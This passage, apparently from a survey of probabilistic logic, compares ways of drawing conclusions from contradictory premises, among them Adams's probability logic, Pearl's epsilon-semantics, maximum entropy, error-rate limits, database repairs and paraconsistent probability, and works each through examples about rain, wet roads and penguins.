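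McCutcheon finds the same ambiguity, an instance of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, in Grove's model. Certainty about the officer's odds has probability zero there, so one has to approximate it. If one conditions on the officer's probability for Red Second Company being below ε, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3 as ε shrinks to 0. If one conditions instead on his probability for Headquarters given Red being above 1−ε, the probability of Blue approaches 1/2.

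The result also depends on how the message is worded. "If you aren't in Red Headquarters, you are certainly in Blue" rules out the same quadrant, but the Adams formula keeps Red Headquarters at 1/4 and makes Blue 3/4. McCutcheon concludes that, without an explanation of why the officer sent the message, the probability of Blue should lie between 1/2 and 2/3 when the stated conditional probability is 1.

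### Contradictory conditionals

One person now reports "if it rains, the road gets wet" and another reports "if it rains, the road stays dry". These are consistent in classical logic because both are true in every world without rain. Conditioning on both deletes the two rainy worlds, so rain gets probability 0 and the probability of a wet road falls to 0.2/0.6, or 1/3.

Adams conditioning with certainty fails at the second report. Conditioning on the first report moves all the weight of "r only" to "both". Conditioning on the second then requires dividing by the probability of a dry road given rain, which is now 0. Under the convention x/0 = 0, which Bergstra adopts, the formula returns numbers, but they add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

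Each step is defined if the reports give the road's condition a probability of 1−ε given rain, instead of 1. After the first report, "both" has weight 0.4(1−ε) and "r only" has 0.4ε. The second report swaps these weights. As ε goes to zero, the probability that the road is dry given rain goes to 1. If the reports come in the opposite order, the probability that it is wet given rain goes to 1. The last report determines the limit, as it does under Jeffrey's rule. The probability of rain stays at 0.4.

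Under minimum relative entropy, the last report also determines P(w|r), but rain becomes less probable at each step. With ε = 0.1, the probability of rain falls from 0.4 to 0.38 and then to 0.10. With ε = 0.01 it ends at 0.006, and in the limit it is 0, as under deletion. Two ways of updating can therefore agree on every individual conditional probability and still approach different probabilities of rain.

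McNamara (2024), in *Learning 'If'*, reads the reports another way, replacing worlds with ordered lists of worlds. An ordinary sentence is true of a list if it is true at the first world in the list. "If A then C" is true if C holds at the first world in the list where A holds. With suitable probabilities for the lists, the probability of "if A then C" equals P(C|A), and learning it leaves P(A) unchanged. McNamara proves that applying Jeffrey's rule to "if A then C" and "if A then not-C" is then equivalent to Adams conditioning on the original worlds.

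On this reading the two reports about the road do contradict each other. No list makes both true, so conditioning on both gives 0/0. If we give each report Kido's error rate, the limit is the prior, as it was for w and not-w, because every list makes exactly one report true.

| Method | Rain | Wet road given rain |
|---|---|---|
| deletion, with "if" read classically | 0 | undefined |
| Adams conditioning, limit, "wet" last | 0.4 | 1 |
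| Adams conditioning, limit, "dry" last | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kido's limit, with "if" read as McNamara proposes | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The last row suits two observers who disagree about a road, because their disagreement is no reason to think rain less likely. Deletion suits a mathematician who has derived both C and not-C from A and concludes that A is false. Adams conditioning can't represent that inference because it holds the probability of A fixed. Kido's limit can represent it when "if" has its classical meaning. Both reports are then true in a world without rain, but one is false in any rainy world, so the limit gives rain probability 0.

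## Adams's probability logic: a limit over all probability functions

Ernest Adams's logic of conditionals, which inspired Adams conditioning, also uses a limit. Adams let the premises become more and more probable and asked what must then be probable under every probability function, whereas Kido fixes one prior and lets errors in the reports become rarer. If the premises are consistent and the prior is positive everywhere, both limits make the same factual conclusions certain. If the premises are contradictory, every conclusion still follows under Adams's limit, but not under Kido's.

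### Probable premises and probable conclusions

Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, counts an inference as reasonable if one can make the conclusion as probable as one likes by making the premises probable enough. More exactly, for every η above 0 there must be a δ above 0 such that every probability function that gives each premise a probability of at least 1−δ gives the conclusion a probability of at least 1−η. This relation is called *probabilistic entailment*. For example, let r be "it rains" and w be "the road is wet". Then r and "if r then w" probabilistically entail w, because w is at least 99% probable whenever both premises are at least 99.5% probable.

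Adams takes the probability of "if r then w" to be P(w|r), not the probability that r is false or w is true. He argues for this using bets. A bet that the road gets wet if it rains is called off if it doesn't rain, so it is a good bet when winning is much more likely than losing. Suppose John sends a telegram saying he will arrive on the 10 o'clock plane or, failing that, the 2 o'clock. The telegram is a good reason to accept "John will arrive on the 10 o'clock plane" and to reject "if he doesn't arrive on the 10 o'clock plane, he will arrive on the 11 o'clock", although in classical logic the first entails the second.

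The same reading blocks some inferences that look valid. One of Adams's examples has the premises "if Brown wins the election, Smith will retire" and "if Smith dies before the election, Brown will win", and the conclusion "if Smith dies before the election, he will retire". Suppose Smith has a 0.1% chance of dying before the election, in which case Brown certainly wins. Otherwise Brown wins half the time, and Smith retires whenever Brown wins. The premises have probabilities of 99.8% and 100%, but the conclusion has probability 0. Lowering the chance that Smith dies first brings the first premise closer to certainty, but the conclusion's probability stays at 0.

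Adams gives a test that replaces the search through all probability functions with a check of the worlds. A world *verifies* "if A then C" if A and C are both true in it, and *falsifies* it if A is true and C is false. If A is false, it does neither. A conclusion follows from a finite list of premises exactly when some part of the list meets two conditions:

1. Every world that falsifies the conclusion falsifies at least one premise in that part.
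2. Every world that verifies at least one premise in that part and falsifies none of them also verifies the conclusion.

The election inference fails the second condition. When Brown wins and Smith lives and retires, the first premise is verified and neither premise is falsified, but the conclusion is neither verified nor falsified because its antecedent is false.

Such failures occur only when the conclusion is a conditional. Adams proves that if the conclusion contains no "if" of this kind, probabilistic entailment coincides with classical entailment. For ordinary factual sentences, then, replacing truth with high probability doesn't change what follows from what, even when the premises are contradictory.

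### The uncertainty theorem

The *uncertainty* of a sentence is the probability that it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. This holds because the conclusion can be false only in worlds where at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

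If r and "if r then w" (read classically) each have probability 0.9, w therefore has probability at least 0.8. It is exactly 0.8 if r and w are both true with probability 0.8, only r is true with probability 0.1, and neither is true with probability 0.1. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state a partial converse. If the argument needs all its premises, some probability function makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or to 1 if the sum exceeds 1. When the "if" means a conditional probability, the lower bound on the probability of w can be higher. With P(r) and P(w|r) both at 0.9, the probability of w is at least their product, 0.81.

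Premises that are each nearly certain can together entail a conclusion with probability 0. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each sentence of the form "ticket n loses" has probability 0.999, but together the thousand sentences entail "every ticket loses", which has probability 0.

Adams and Levine also consider a telephone survey of 1,000 people, in which 629 said they were Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every answer. "At least 600 are Democrats" is false only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong answers among the 629 is 6.29, so the chance that 30 or more are wrong is at most 6.29/30, or 21%. It reaches that maximum when either exactly 30 answers are wrong or none are. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a billion. Adams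 and Levine don't assume independence, because they regard it as an inductive assumption about the world rather than a matter of logic. Kido's model does assume independence for its reports.

### Why contradictory premises still entail everything

Inconsistent premises entail "w and not-w", which has uncertainty 1 under every probability function. By the theorem, the premises' uncertainties must add up to at least 1. So n inconsistent premises cannot all have probabilities above 1−1/n, since their uncertainties would then add up to less than 1.

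The highest probability that w and not-w can both have at once is 1/2. For r, "if r then w" and not-w, the maximum is 2/3, and only one distribution reaches it, with probability 1/3 each on "neither", "r only" and "both". The maximum rises with the number of premises. An author who believes all 300 claims in a book, but also that at least one of them is wrong, has 301 jointly inconsistent beliefs. Each can still have a probability of 99.67%, so the author can reasonably be confident of each one.

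Adams's definition requires more than confidence in each premise, because δ must be able to go to zero. If n premises are inconsistent and δ is below 1/n, no probability function gives every premise a probability of at least 1−δ. It is then vacuously true, for any conclusion, that every function that makes the premises this probable makes the conclusion probable. This is the classical argument for explosion, with probability functions in place of worlds. Bamber, whose logic in *Entailment in Probability of Thresholded Generalizations* develops Adams's, includes in the definition that an inconsistent set entails everything.

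A weaker requirement is to make the premises only as probable as they can jointly be. For r, "if r then w" and not-w, this gives rain a probability of 2/3, as does Kido's limit if all four worlds have equal priors. In the book example, if every combination of true and false claims is equally probable beforehand, Kido's limit gives each of the 301 beliefs a probability of 300/301, the highest probability they can all have. But the weaker requirement doesn't always determine a single answer. Given r, w and not-w, it requires the road to be wet with probability 1/2 but allows any probability of rain from 1/2 to 1.

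### Every probability function, or only one

Adams's limit covers every probability function that makes the premises probable, while Kido's uses a single prior. Adams also requires the premises to become probable, while Kido requires only the reports of them to become reliable. Reliable reports of w and of not-w can both occur, so neither w nor not-w has to be probable after conditioning on them.

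| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow, for Adams? | Kido's limit, with the prior from the ten observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, if r then w | wet road | yes | 1 |
| w | rain | no | 0.6 |
| r, w, not-w | rain | yes | 1 |
| r, w, not-w | no rain | yes | 0 |
| r, w, not-w | wet road | yes | 0.75 |

In the second row, the functions covered by Adams's "no" all make w certain, but some give rain probability 0 and others give it 1. Adams's logic provides no basis for choosing among them, which is an advantage for finding out what the premises guarantee whatever else a person believes. Kido obtains 0.6 because the prior supplies information that the premises don't contain.

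Conditioning a single prior on the premises without allowing for errors would give 0/0 again. If we allowed for errors but fixed no prior, we would avoid explosion, but most other answers would be undetermined. For example, given r, w and not-w, the probability that the road is wet could be anything between 0 and 1.

### Clashing conditionals

In Adams's logic, "if it rains, the road gets wet" and "if it rains, the road stays dry" can't both be nearly certain if rain has positive probability, because P(w|r) and P(not-w|r) then add up to 1. As early as 1965, Adams stipulated that a conditional has probability 1 when its antecedent has probability 0. Both statements can then be certain, but only if rain has probability 0, so together they entail that it won't rain.

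Adams was uncomfortable with the result. If one person says that Smith will retire if Brown wins, and another says that Smith won't retire if Brown wins, we should conclude that one of them wasn't justified, not that Brown will lose. In *The Indicative Conditional*, a chapter of a 1975 book, Adams dropped the stipulation and left the case of antecedents with probability zero as an open problem. Bamber notes that the stipulation was restored in a 1986 paper.

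The philosopher Vann McGee objected to the stipulation in 1994, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* recounts. If we require premises to have probability exactly 1, rather than near 1, the stipulation makes all the classical inferences that Adams had rejected valid again. In the election example, "if Smith dies before the election, he will retire" has probability 0 however small the chance of his death, but probability 1 when that chance is exactly 0. McGee replaced the stipulation with Popper functions, which can assign 0 to the conditional in both cases. He proved that the same inferences are then valid whether premises must have probability 1 or only probability near 1.

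A stricter option is to admit only functions that give every antecedent a positive probability. The two statements about the road are then inconsistent and entail everything, as w and not-w do. This choice matters only for conditionals. The premises r, w and not-w entail everything under either option, because no probability function can make both w and not-w highly probable.

### Birds fly, penguins don't

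With the stricter option, a set of conditionals is consistent if, for every δ above 0, some such function gives each of them probability at least 1−δ. The standard test case has three rules: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. In classical logic, they entail that there are no penguins. Under Adams's definition, they are consistent even if penguins exist. If 99 out of 100 birds are flying birds other than penguins and one is a flightless penguin, "birds fly" has probability 0.99 and the other two rules have probability 1. Making penguins rarer brings the first rule's probability arbitrarily close to 1.

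Consistency can be checked without constructing such functions. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl (1990), in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, call a rule *tolerated* by a set if some world verifies the rule and falsifies nothing in the set. They set aside the tolerated rules and repeat the check on the rest. If rules remain and none is tolerated, the set is inconsistent. For example, a flying bird that isn't a penguin verifies "birds fly" and falsifies nothing. With that rule set aside, a flightless penguin verifies the other two, so the set is consistent.

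The rules still entail "penguins don't fly", as well as the more specific "birds that are penguins don't fly". "Birds that are penguins fly" doesn't follow from "birds fly", because a general rule can be highly probable while failing for a rare subclass. The rules also entail that birds are usually not penguins. If each of the three rules has a probability of at least 0.99, at most about 1% of birds are penguins.

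Suppose we learn that a particular animal, Tweety, is a penguin. If we add "Tweety is a penguin" as a fourth premise, every conclusion follows in Adams's logic, because all four sentences about Tweety would have to be nearly certain, and their probabilities can't all exceed 3/4. As with the emu, we have to put the fact in the antecedent instead and ask for the probability that Tweety flies given that it is a penguin, which is near 0.

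van Rooij and Mirabile (2022), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Entailment*, press this difference between an assertion and something newly learned. From "if A then B", "if B then C" and A, Adams's logic infers C, although it refuses to infer "if A then C" from the first two premises alone. So it accepts the step from "penguins are birds", "birds fly" and "Tweety is a penguin" to "Tweety flies". If we have only just learned that Tweety is a penguin, the step is a bad one, because the news makes "if Tweety is a bird, it flies" improbable. They argue, partly from an experiment with 159 participants, that inferences like this aren't acceptable when the factual premise is new information.

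If the three rules are read as classical conditionals about Tweety, the fact "penguin" is added, and all eight worlds have the same prior, Kido's limit avoids explosion, but its answer isn't good either.

| Penguin | Bird | Flies | Premise or premises falsified | Premises true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | penguins don't fly | 3 |
| yes | yes | no | birds fly | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | penguins don't fly, penguins are birds | 2 |
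| yes | no | no | penguins are birds | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | penguin | 3 |
| no | yes | no | birds fly, penguin | 2 |
| no | no | yes | penguin | 3 |
| no | no | no | penguin | 3 |

No world makes all four premises true, but six worlds make three of them true. Tweety flies in three of these six and is a penguin in three, so each has probability 1/2, even though two of the premises are that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly.

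A realistic prior makes this worse. Suppose the data contain 99 flying birds, one flightless penguin and 100 dogs. Each of these 200 animals makes exactly three premises true, so they tie and keep their prior probabilities. The probability that Tweety is a penguin is then 0.5%, the same as before the report. If we treat "penguin" as certain and allow only the three rules to be wrong, the uniform prior gives a 1/3 chance that Tweety flies, which is better but still too high.

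The mistake is to treat the rules as reports about Tweety that are either right or wrong. "Birds fly" summarises many animals, and a flightless penguin doesn't make it false. The data on the 200 animals already contain what the rules summarise, so with "penguin" as the only premise, Kido's limit correctly gives Tweety no chance of flying. The method does badly here if someone enters the rules as premises instead of leaving them in the prior.

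### Pearl's ε-semantics

Knowledge bases often contain rules without the data behind them. Judea Pearl adapted Adams's logic to this case as *ε-semantics* in *Logic and Probability*, a chapter of *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). The rule "birds fly" then means that P(flies|bird) is at least 1−ε, where ε is the share of exceptions that a rule may have, rather than the error rate of a report. A new rule follows from the old ones if, as ε goes to zero, its probability goes to 1 under every distribution that satisfies them.

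The consistency test lets a program distinguish an exception from a contradiction. Penguins are an exception to "birds fly", but "birds fly" and "birds don't fly" together fail the test, so the program can report a fault before anyone queries it. *Deciding Consistency of Databases Containing Defeasible and Strict Information* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1989) extended the test to collections that mix rules that allow exceptions with rules that don't, and showed that it runs in polynomial time if the rules have a simple "if these, then that" form.

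ε-semantics is very cautious because it quantifies over all distributions. According to Benferhat, Saffiotti and Smets, in *Belief functions and default reasoning*, its consequences are those of a system that researchers commonly regard as the minimal core of any reasonable logic for rules with exceptions. It doesn't infer that red birds fly from "birds fly", since under some distributions the red birds are a tiny flightless minority. It also doesn't infer that penguins have legs from "birds have legs", because penguins might be exceptional in that respect too. The rules alone don't exclude such distributions, even though people who hear that birds fly don't have them in mind.

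### Choosing one sequence by maximum entropy

Goldszmidt and colleagues keep Pearl's constraints, but for each ε they consider only the distribution that satisfies the rules and has the greatest *entropy*, −Σ P(world) × log P(world), which is larger the more evenly the probability is spread. These distributions form a single sequence as ε shrinks, and a rule counts as a plausible conclusion if its probability goes to 1 along that sequence. Kido's limit also uses a single sequence, but here the rules constrain it as conditional probabilities, as in Adams's limit.

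They show that, for small ε, the weight of a world is a product of factors, one for each rule that the world falsifies. The factors adjust until every rule has the permitted share of exceptions. For the three rules about birds and penguins, the leading terms are these:

| World | Rules falsified | Weight before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| flying bird, not a penguin | none | 1 |
| flightless bird, not a penguin | birds fly | ε/2 |
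| neither bird nor penguin, flying | none | 1 |
| neither bird nor penguin, flightless | none | 1 |
| penguin, bird, flightless | birds fly | ε/2 |
| penguin, bird, flying | penguins don't fly | ε²/2 |
| penguin, not a bird, flightless | penguins are birds | ε²/2 |
| penguin, not a bird, flying | both penguin rules | ε⁴/4 |

Two worlds falsify only "birds fly". Together they may weigh ε times as much as the flying birds, so each gets ε/2. The flying penguins may weigh only ε times as much as the flightless penguins, so they get ε²/2. Given that Tweety is a penguin, almost all the weight is therefore on the world where it doesn't fly.

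In Kido's limit, each false premise multiplies a world's weight by ε, whether the premise concerns all birds or only penguins. Here, breaking a rule about penguins multiplies the weight by ε² and breaking "birds fly" multiplies it by ε, so the specific rule takes priority over the general one. The exponents act like the penalties in penalty logic, or like ranks, but they follow from the rules, so nobody has to assign them.

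The method also yields the conclusions that ε-semantics misses. No rule mentions colour, so the distribution with the greatest entropy makes colour independent of flight, and it follows that red birds fly. If we add the rule "birds have wings", a wingless penguin breaks one more rule than a winged one, so it follows that penguins have wings. The principle of maximum entropy adds the assumption that exceptions to one rule are unrelated to exceptions to another, which the premises don't state.

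The assumption shares some weaknesses with Kido's independent errors. Goldszmidt and colleagues observe that the result depends on how one writes the rules. Suppose two lamps normally work, and we learn that at least one is broken. With a separate rule for each lamp, two broken lamps break two rules and one broken lamp breaks one, so we conclude that only one is broken. With the single rule "normally both lamps work", every remaining world breaks the same rule, so we can't tell whether one or both are broken. They suggest that the choice of wording could be informative, since two rules present the lamps as independent and one rule presents them as related. Kido's assumption could be defended in the same way. They think a more serious weakness is that the method can't use causal information. Deciding whether a rule is a plausible conclusion is also NP-complete in general, even for simple rules.

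The rules also have to share the same ε. Grove, Halpern and Koller's *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* (1994) allows each approximate statement its own tolerance, and recommends using different ones unless we know that they are equal. The tolerances matter when rules conflict and neither is more specific. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, and the rules are that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans aren't. If the permitted shares of exceptions are c₁ε for the rule about Quakers and c₂ε for the rule about Republicans, the maximum-entropy probability that Nixon is a pacifist goes to c₂/(c₁ + c₂), the same formula as for two conflicting reports about a road with a prior of 1/2. The probability is 50% if the tolerances are equal, and 75% if Republicans may have three times as many exceptions as Quakers.

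## Whether a limit is needed: the argument, its premises and the alternatives

Kido claims that a limit is necessary, which is a stronger claim than that it gives good answers. Kido writes that when the premises are contradictory, the probability "can only be obtained by the use of limit", and in an earlier paper writes that the limit "needs to be introduced". A full argument for the necessity of a limit would be as follows.

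1. Reasoners sometimes have to work from premises that contradict one another.
2. Some conclusions from such premises are better than others.
3. The ratio definition gives no value in these cases, and changing the prior doesn't help.
4. Conventions that assign a value to 0/0 throw away premises that nobody disputes.
5. So conditional probability has to be a limit, taken as the error rate of the premises goes to zero.

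Within classical probability, the claims about the ratio definition and about conventions are sound. Every probability function gives a contradiction probability 0, and any rule that joins the premises into one sentence has to treat all contradictions alike. The two remaining objections are that nobody should reason from contradictory premises and that some method can do so without a limit.

### Correcting the premises first

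If premises contradict each other, at least one is false. The obvious response is to find and remove the false premises, then condition on the rest. Jaynes's robot does this, and people treat misprints the same way.

This works when somebody can tell which premise is false. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) covers a case where that is hard. Programs that infer causes from data run many statistical tests of whether two variables are independent. Each test can be wrong, so the results may be inconsistent. The program can then look for *minimal unsatisfiable sets*, which are groups of results that cannot all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. It can also look for *minimal correction sets*, which are groups of results whose removal restores consistency, with no unnecessary members. Every minimal correction set includes at least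 one member of every minimal unsatisfiable set.

With the premises r (it rained), w (the road is wet) and not-w, the only minimal conflict is {w, not-w}, and the minimal correction sets are {w} and {not-w}. No minimal correction removes the report of rain, so we can keep it. But the analysis doesn't determine which report about the road to remove. A wet road is certain if we remove not-w and impossible if we remove w. If we keep both corrections open and use the prior from the ten weather observations to divide the probability between them, the probability of a wet road is 0.75, the same as its value in the limit. Correcting the premises first has then become a method for reasoning from contradictory premises.

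Conflicts between numbers can be just as hard to trace. *Probabilistic Deduction* (Fan, 2022) gives three statements that no distribution satisfies. In a weather version, rain has probability 0.9, a wet road has probability 0.9 given rain, and a wet road has probability 0.8. The first two imply that rain and a wet road occur together with probability 0.81, which is more than the 0.8 given for a wet road. Lowering one of the 0.9s to 0.88 would remove the conflict, and so would raising 0.8 to 0.81, but the statements give no reason to prefer any of these changes.

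Sometimes no correction to inconsistent premises is sensible. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson takes these paradoxes to show that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and that joining well-supported conclusions with "and" is unreliable. The writer of the book with 300 claims has no reason to drop any particular claim, and dropping the admission of error would be worse.

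The policy also doesn't work for contradictions that nobody has found, and no general algorithm finds them all. People who manage large collections of data therefore don't rely on correction alone. LINDA (2026), a workshop on inconsistent data, describes two approaches that can be combined. One changes the data to restore consistency, and the other returns meaningful answers despite the contradictions.

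Rafiee Rad (2022), in *Probabilistic Entailment on First Order Languages and Reasoning with Inconsistencies*, proposes a correction that doesn't require identifying the false premise. It treats a contradiction as a sign that the premises are uncertain, and replaces them with the least uncertain version that some probability function can satisfy. For w and not-w alone, that means a probability of 1/2 each. This method needs no limit, but it also uses no prior, so it gives a probability of 1/2 that the road is wet even for someone who knows that roads in the area are nearly always dry.

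A different objection is that nobody judges some conclusions from contradictory premises to be better than others. According to the objector, people who say that it probably rained are instead judging how probable rain is given that somebody reported rain, somebody reported a wet road and somebody reported a dry one. That evidence is consistent, so the ratio definition applies. This seems right as a description of what people do, and the model of noisy reports depends on it. But the objector still concedes that this question has better and worse answers, and disputes only whether they can be called "the probability of rain given r, w and not-w". Kyburg wanted a theory that gave such answers, because "logic is impotent in the face of inconsistent premises" and inductive inference might do better.

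### Choosing the best worlds directly

Even if some conclusions from contradictory premises are better than others, finding the good ones doesn't require a limit. The limit always equals the prior conditioned on the worlds that make the most premises true, so one can adopt that as the definition. The papers that use the limit already contain what this definition needs. *Towards Unifying Logical Entailment and Statistical Estimation* (2022) calls a world an "approximate model" of contradictory premises if it makes every member of a largest consistent subset true, and Kido has a symbol for the set of all such worlds. Neither definition uses an error rate.

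A better defence of the limit is that it explains why the number of true premises should matter. The direct definition stipulates this, whereas the limit derives it from the assumption that errors are independent, equally common and very rare. The limit can also be adapted if that assumption is wrong. If two witnesses repeat the same neighbour's story, for example, one can include that in the model of errors and take the limit again, whereas with the direct definition one can only change the list of premises.

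But one can also justify counting without taking a limit. For any fixed error rate below one half, a report is more likely in a world where it is true than in one where it is false, so the best worlds are those in which the whole list of reports was most likely. Statisticians call this way of choosing hypotheses *maximum likelihood*. It selects the same worlds whether the error rate is 1% or 40%, so one doesn't need to know the rate. The prior can then divide the probability among those worlds.

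The weakness of this justification is that it mixes two methods. Ordinary conditioning weights every world by its prior times the likelihood of the evidence, whereas maximum likelihood drops a world as soon as another makes one more premise true, however low that other world's prior. In a desert where it rains one day in a thousand, maximum likelihood would make rain certain after a single report of it. The limit gives the same result, but it also shows when that result would be right, namely when errors are far rarer than rain. Its main contribution seems to be making explicit the idealisation under which ordinary conditioning would agree with picking the best worlds.

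Another option is to let the error rate be a positive infinitesimal ε, although a contradiction still has probability zero. The probability that it rained, given r, w and not-w, is then about 1 − 1.5ε, and rounding to the nearest ordinary number gives 1. This is the limit in another notation, so it is hardly an alternative.

Database researchers have long selected consistent parts of their data without using limits. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) defines a *repair* of an inconsistent knowledge base as a maximal subset of its facts that is consistent with its general rules. "AR" semantics accepts what follows from every repair, and "brave" semantics accepts what follows from at least one. These are Rescher and Manor's inevitable and weak consequences, except that the general rules are always kept.

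Keeping the rules changes the result. Suppose "if it rains, the road gets wet" is a general rule and the facts are r and not-w. The repairs are {r} and {not-w}, so neither fact holds under AR semantics. If we instead treat the rule as certain, rank worlds by how many of the facts are true in them, and use the prior from the ten observations, the best worlds are "neither" and "both", and the probability of rain is 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. Repairs alone can't give this probability because they don't include a prior.

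### Keeping a realistic error rate

Statisticians usually estimate how often a source errs and keep the error rate fixed at that value. Every list of reports then has some chance of occurring, so conflicting reports never produce 0/0, and the ratio definition is enough to condition on them.

*Markov logic networks* are a widely used version of this idea in artificial intelligence. Each sentence gets a weight, and the probability of a world is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the sentences true in it. A weight of ln((1−ε)/ε) has the same effect as an error rate of ε, so error rates of 10% and 1% correspond to weights of about 2.2 and 4.6. As the error rate goes to zero, the weight goes to infinity.

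*Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026) brings such weights into logic programming. In its example, one knowledge base contains the rules that resident birds and migratory birds are birds and that nothing is both resident and migratory. A second contains the statement that Jo is a resident bird, and a third that Jo is a migratory bird. Together the three are inconsistent, but it is still natural to conclude that Jo is probably a bird.

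If we read the five statements as ordinary sentences about Jo and give the eight possible worlds equal priors, then at an error rate of 10% Jo is a bird with probability 0.90 and a resident bird with probability 0.61. As the error rate approaches zero, these probabilities approach 1 and 2/3.

The drawback of giving every premise a positive error rate is that consistent premises no longer make their consequences certain. The premises r and "if r then w" entail that the road is wet, so the ratio definition gives a wet road probability 1. With the prior from the ten observations, an error rate of 10% lowers this to 0.853, and an error rate of 1% lowers it to 0.984. Giving the premises that are certain an error rate of zero reduces the problem. The denominator is then zero only if those premises contradict one another or the prior already excluded them.

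This loss may be an advantage when the premises aren't certain. Suppose a hundred unrelated reports are consistent with one another, and each is 99% probable once we have heard it. The probability that all hundred are true is about 37%, but taking the limit makes it 1. That is the right answer if we want to know what the reports imply, as when checking a proof or interpreting a contract, but it is a bad estimate of what is probably the case given that people made them. Doctors and engineers nearly always need that estimate.

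Allowing realistic error rates also lets people use contradictions to estimate how often errors occur. If two moisture sensors disagree on 2% of their readings, and they err independently and equally often, each errs about 1% of the time. Taking the limit means assuming that errors are vanishingly rare, however many contradictions turn up.

Conflicting reports about the road can change the answer about rain if all three reports share one unknown error rate. Suppose that rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50%. The probability of rain is 0.67 after the report of rain alone, and falls to 0.59 after the two conflicting reports about the road. One of those two reports must be wrong, which makes high error rates more probable and the report of rain less trustworthy. With a known error rate, or in the limit, the two reports about the road cancel and don't affect the probability of rain.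 The drop is reasonable if all three reports came from the same batch of cheap sensors, but not if a meteorologist reported the rain and two children reported the road.

### How the statistical and logical methods compare

In *Bridging Statistical and Logical Perspectives on Inconsistency*, Zuccato, George and colleagues put the two traditions into one framework and tested them against each other. A statistical model has a set of possible parameter values, and each value assigns probabilities to the possible outputs for a given input. The paper treats a parameter value as a world and an observation as a premise. The premise is true in that world if the parameter value gives the observation a probability above zero.

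They call a dataset inconsistent with the model if its likelihood is zero for every parameter value, and they show that this happens exactly when no world makes all the observations true. The likelihood is a product with one factor for each observation, and a product is zero only if one of its factors is. So if the likelihood is zero for every parameter value, every world makes at least one observation false. The same thing happens with r, w and not-w, where every world's weight includes a factor of zero.

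The first test used points on a line, each labelled 0 or 1. According to the strict model, every point above some threshold has label 1 and every other point has label 0. A 1 to the left of a 0 contradicts this. Suppose the points 1 to 6 have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Deleting either point 3 or point 4 restores consistency, so there are two largest repairs. Both imply that a new point at 1.5 has label 0 and one at 5.5 has label 1, but they disagree about a point at 3.5, so the method makes no prediction there. If all thresholds were equally probable beforehand, the limit would give that point an even chance of each label.

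Zuccato and colleagues compared predictions from the largest repairs with those from a statistical method, logistic regression, in which the probability of label 1 rises along an S-shaped curve. They used 201 labelled points between −10 and 10 and varied the amount of inconsistency. When the noise was high and constant along the line, the largest repairs gave more accurate predictions, because mislabelled points far from the threshold affected them less. When the noise followed the logistic curve, the two methods were about equally accurate.

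Logistic regression assumes that errors are concentrated near the threshold, and constant noise violates that assumption. A statistical model with a constant error rate would have chosen the thresholds with the fewest errors, which are also the ones given by the largest repairs. So the first result doesn't show that logic handles noise better than statistics. The right model of errors seems to matter more than the choice between the two.

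In the second test, 200 people compared pairs drawn from 20 items. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a contradicts the assumption that preferences form a ranking. The logical method first adds the comparisons that follow from the existing ones. It then removes as few comparisons as possible to break all such cycles, and accepts only what holds under every way of doing so.

The statistical method was a *Mallows model*, which assumes a consensus ranking and gives each person a private ranking that is less probable the further it is from the consensus. Each reported comparison can be wrong with a fixed probability of at most one half. Zuccato and colleagues found that the model's probabilities for the pairs correlated more closely with the repaired comparisons than with the raw ones. When there was little inconsistency, the model sometimes gave too much weight to the consensus and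 favoured repairs that removed more comparisons than necessary. This effect weakened when inconsistency was high, and the model then favoured the smallest repairs.

This measures agreement between two methods, so it can't show which was closer to what people really preferred. The pull towards the consensus may not be a mistake, since other people's rankings are evidence about someone whose own answers are confused, and a list of one person's comparisons leaves that evidence out. Neither test used a limit, because the repairs came from counting deletions and the statistical models kept positive error rates.

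### Changing the logic

The zero in the denominator comes from classical logic, in which no world makes both w and not-w true. Probability theories based on paraconsistent logics don't have this restriction. Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*, start from a logic due to Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn that separates evidence for a sentence from evidence against it. A state of information can contain evidence that the road is wet, evidence that it isn't, both, or neither. The probability p(A) is the total weight of the states with evidence for A, and it obeys three axioms:

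1. p(A) lies between 0 and 1.
2. If A entails B in the Belnap–Dunn logic, p(A) is at most p(B).
3. p(A and B) + p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

Ordinary probabilities satisfy all three, but so do many other functions, including the one that gives every sentence 0.5. In particular, p(A) and p(not-A) don't have to add up to 1, and "A and not-A" can have a positive probability.

To see what happens with r, w and not-w, suppose two observers keep hourly logs for 100 hours. They always agree about rain, but in five hours one writes "wet" and the other "dry".

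| What the logs say about the road | Hours with rain | Hours without rain |
|---|---|---|
| wet only | 29 | 19 |
| dry only | 9 | 38 |
| both wet and dry | 2 | 3 |

Here p(w) is 0.53, p(not-w) is 0.52, and p(w and not-w) is 0.05. The premises r, w and not-w together have probability 0.02, so probabilities conditional on them are defined without a limit. Given all three, rain has probability 0.02/0.02, or 1, and no rain has probability 0. Given only w and not-w, rain has probability 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, again without a limit.

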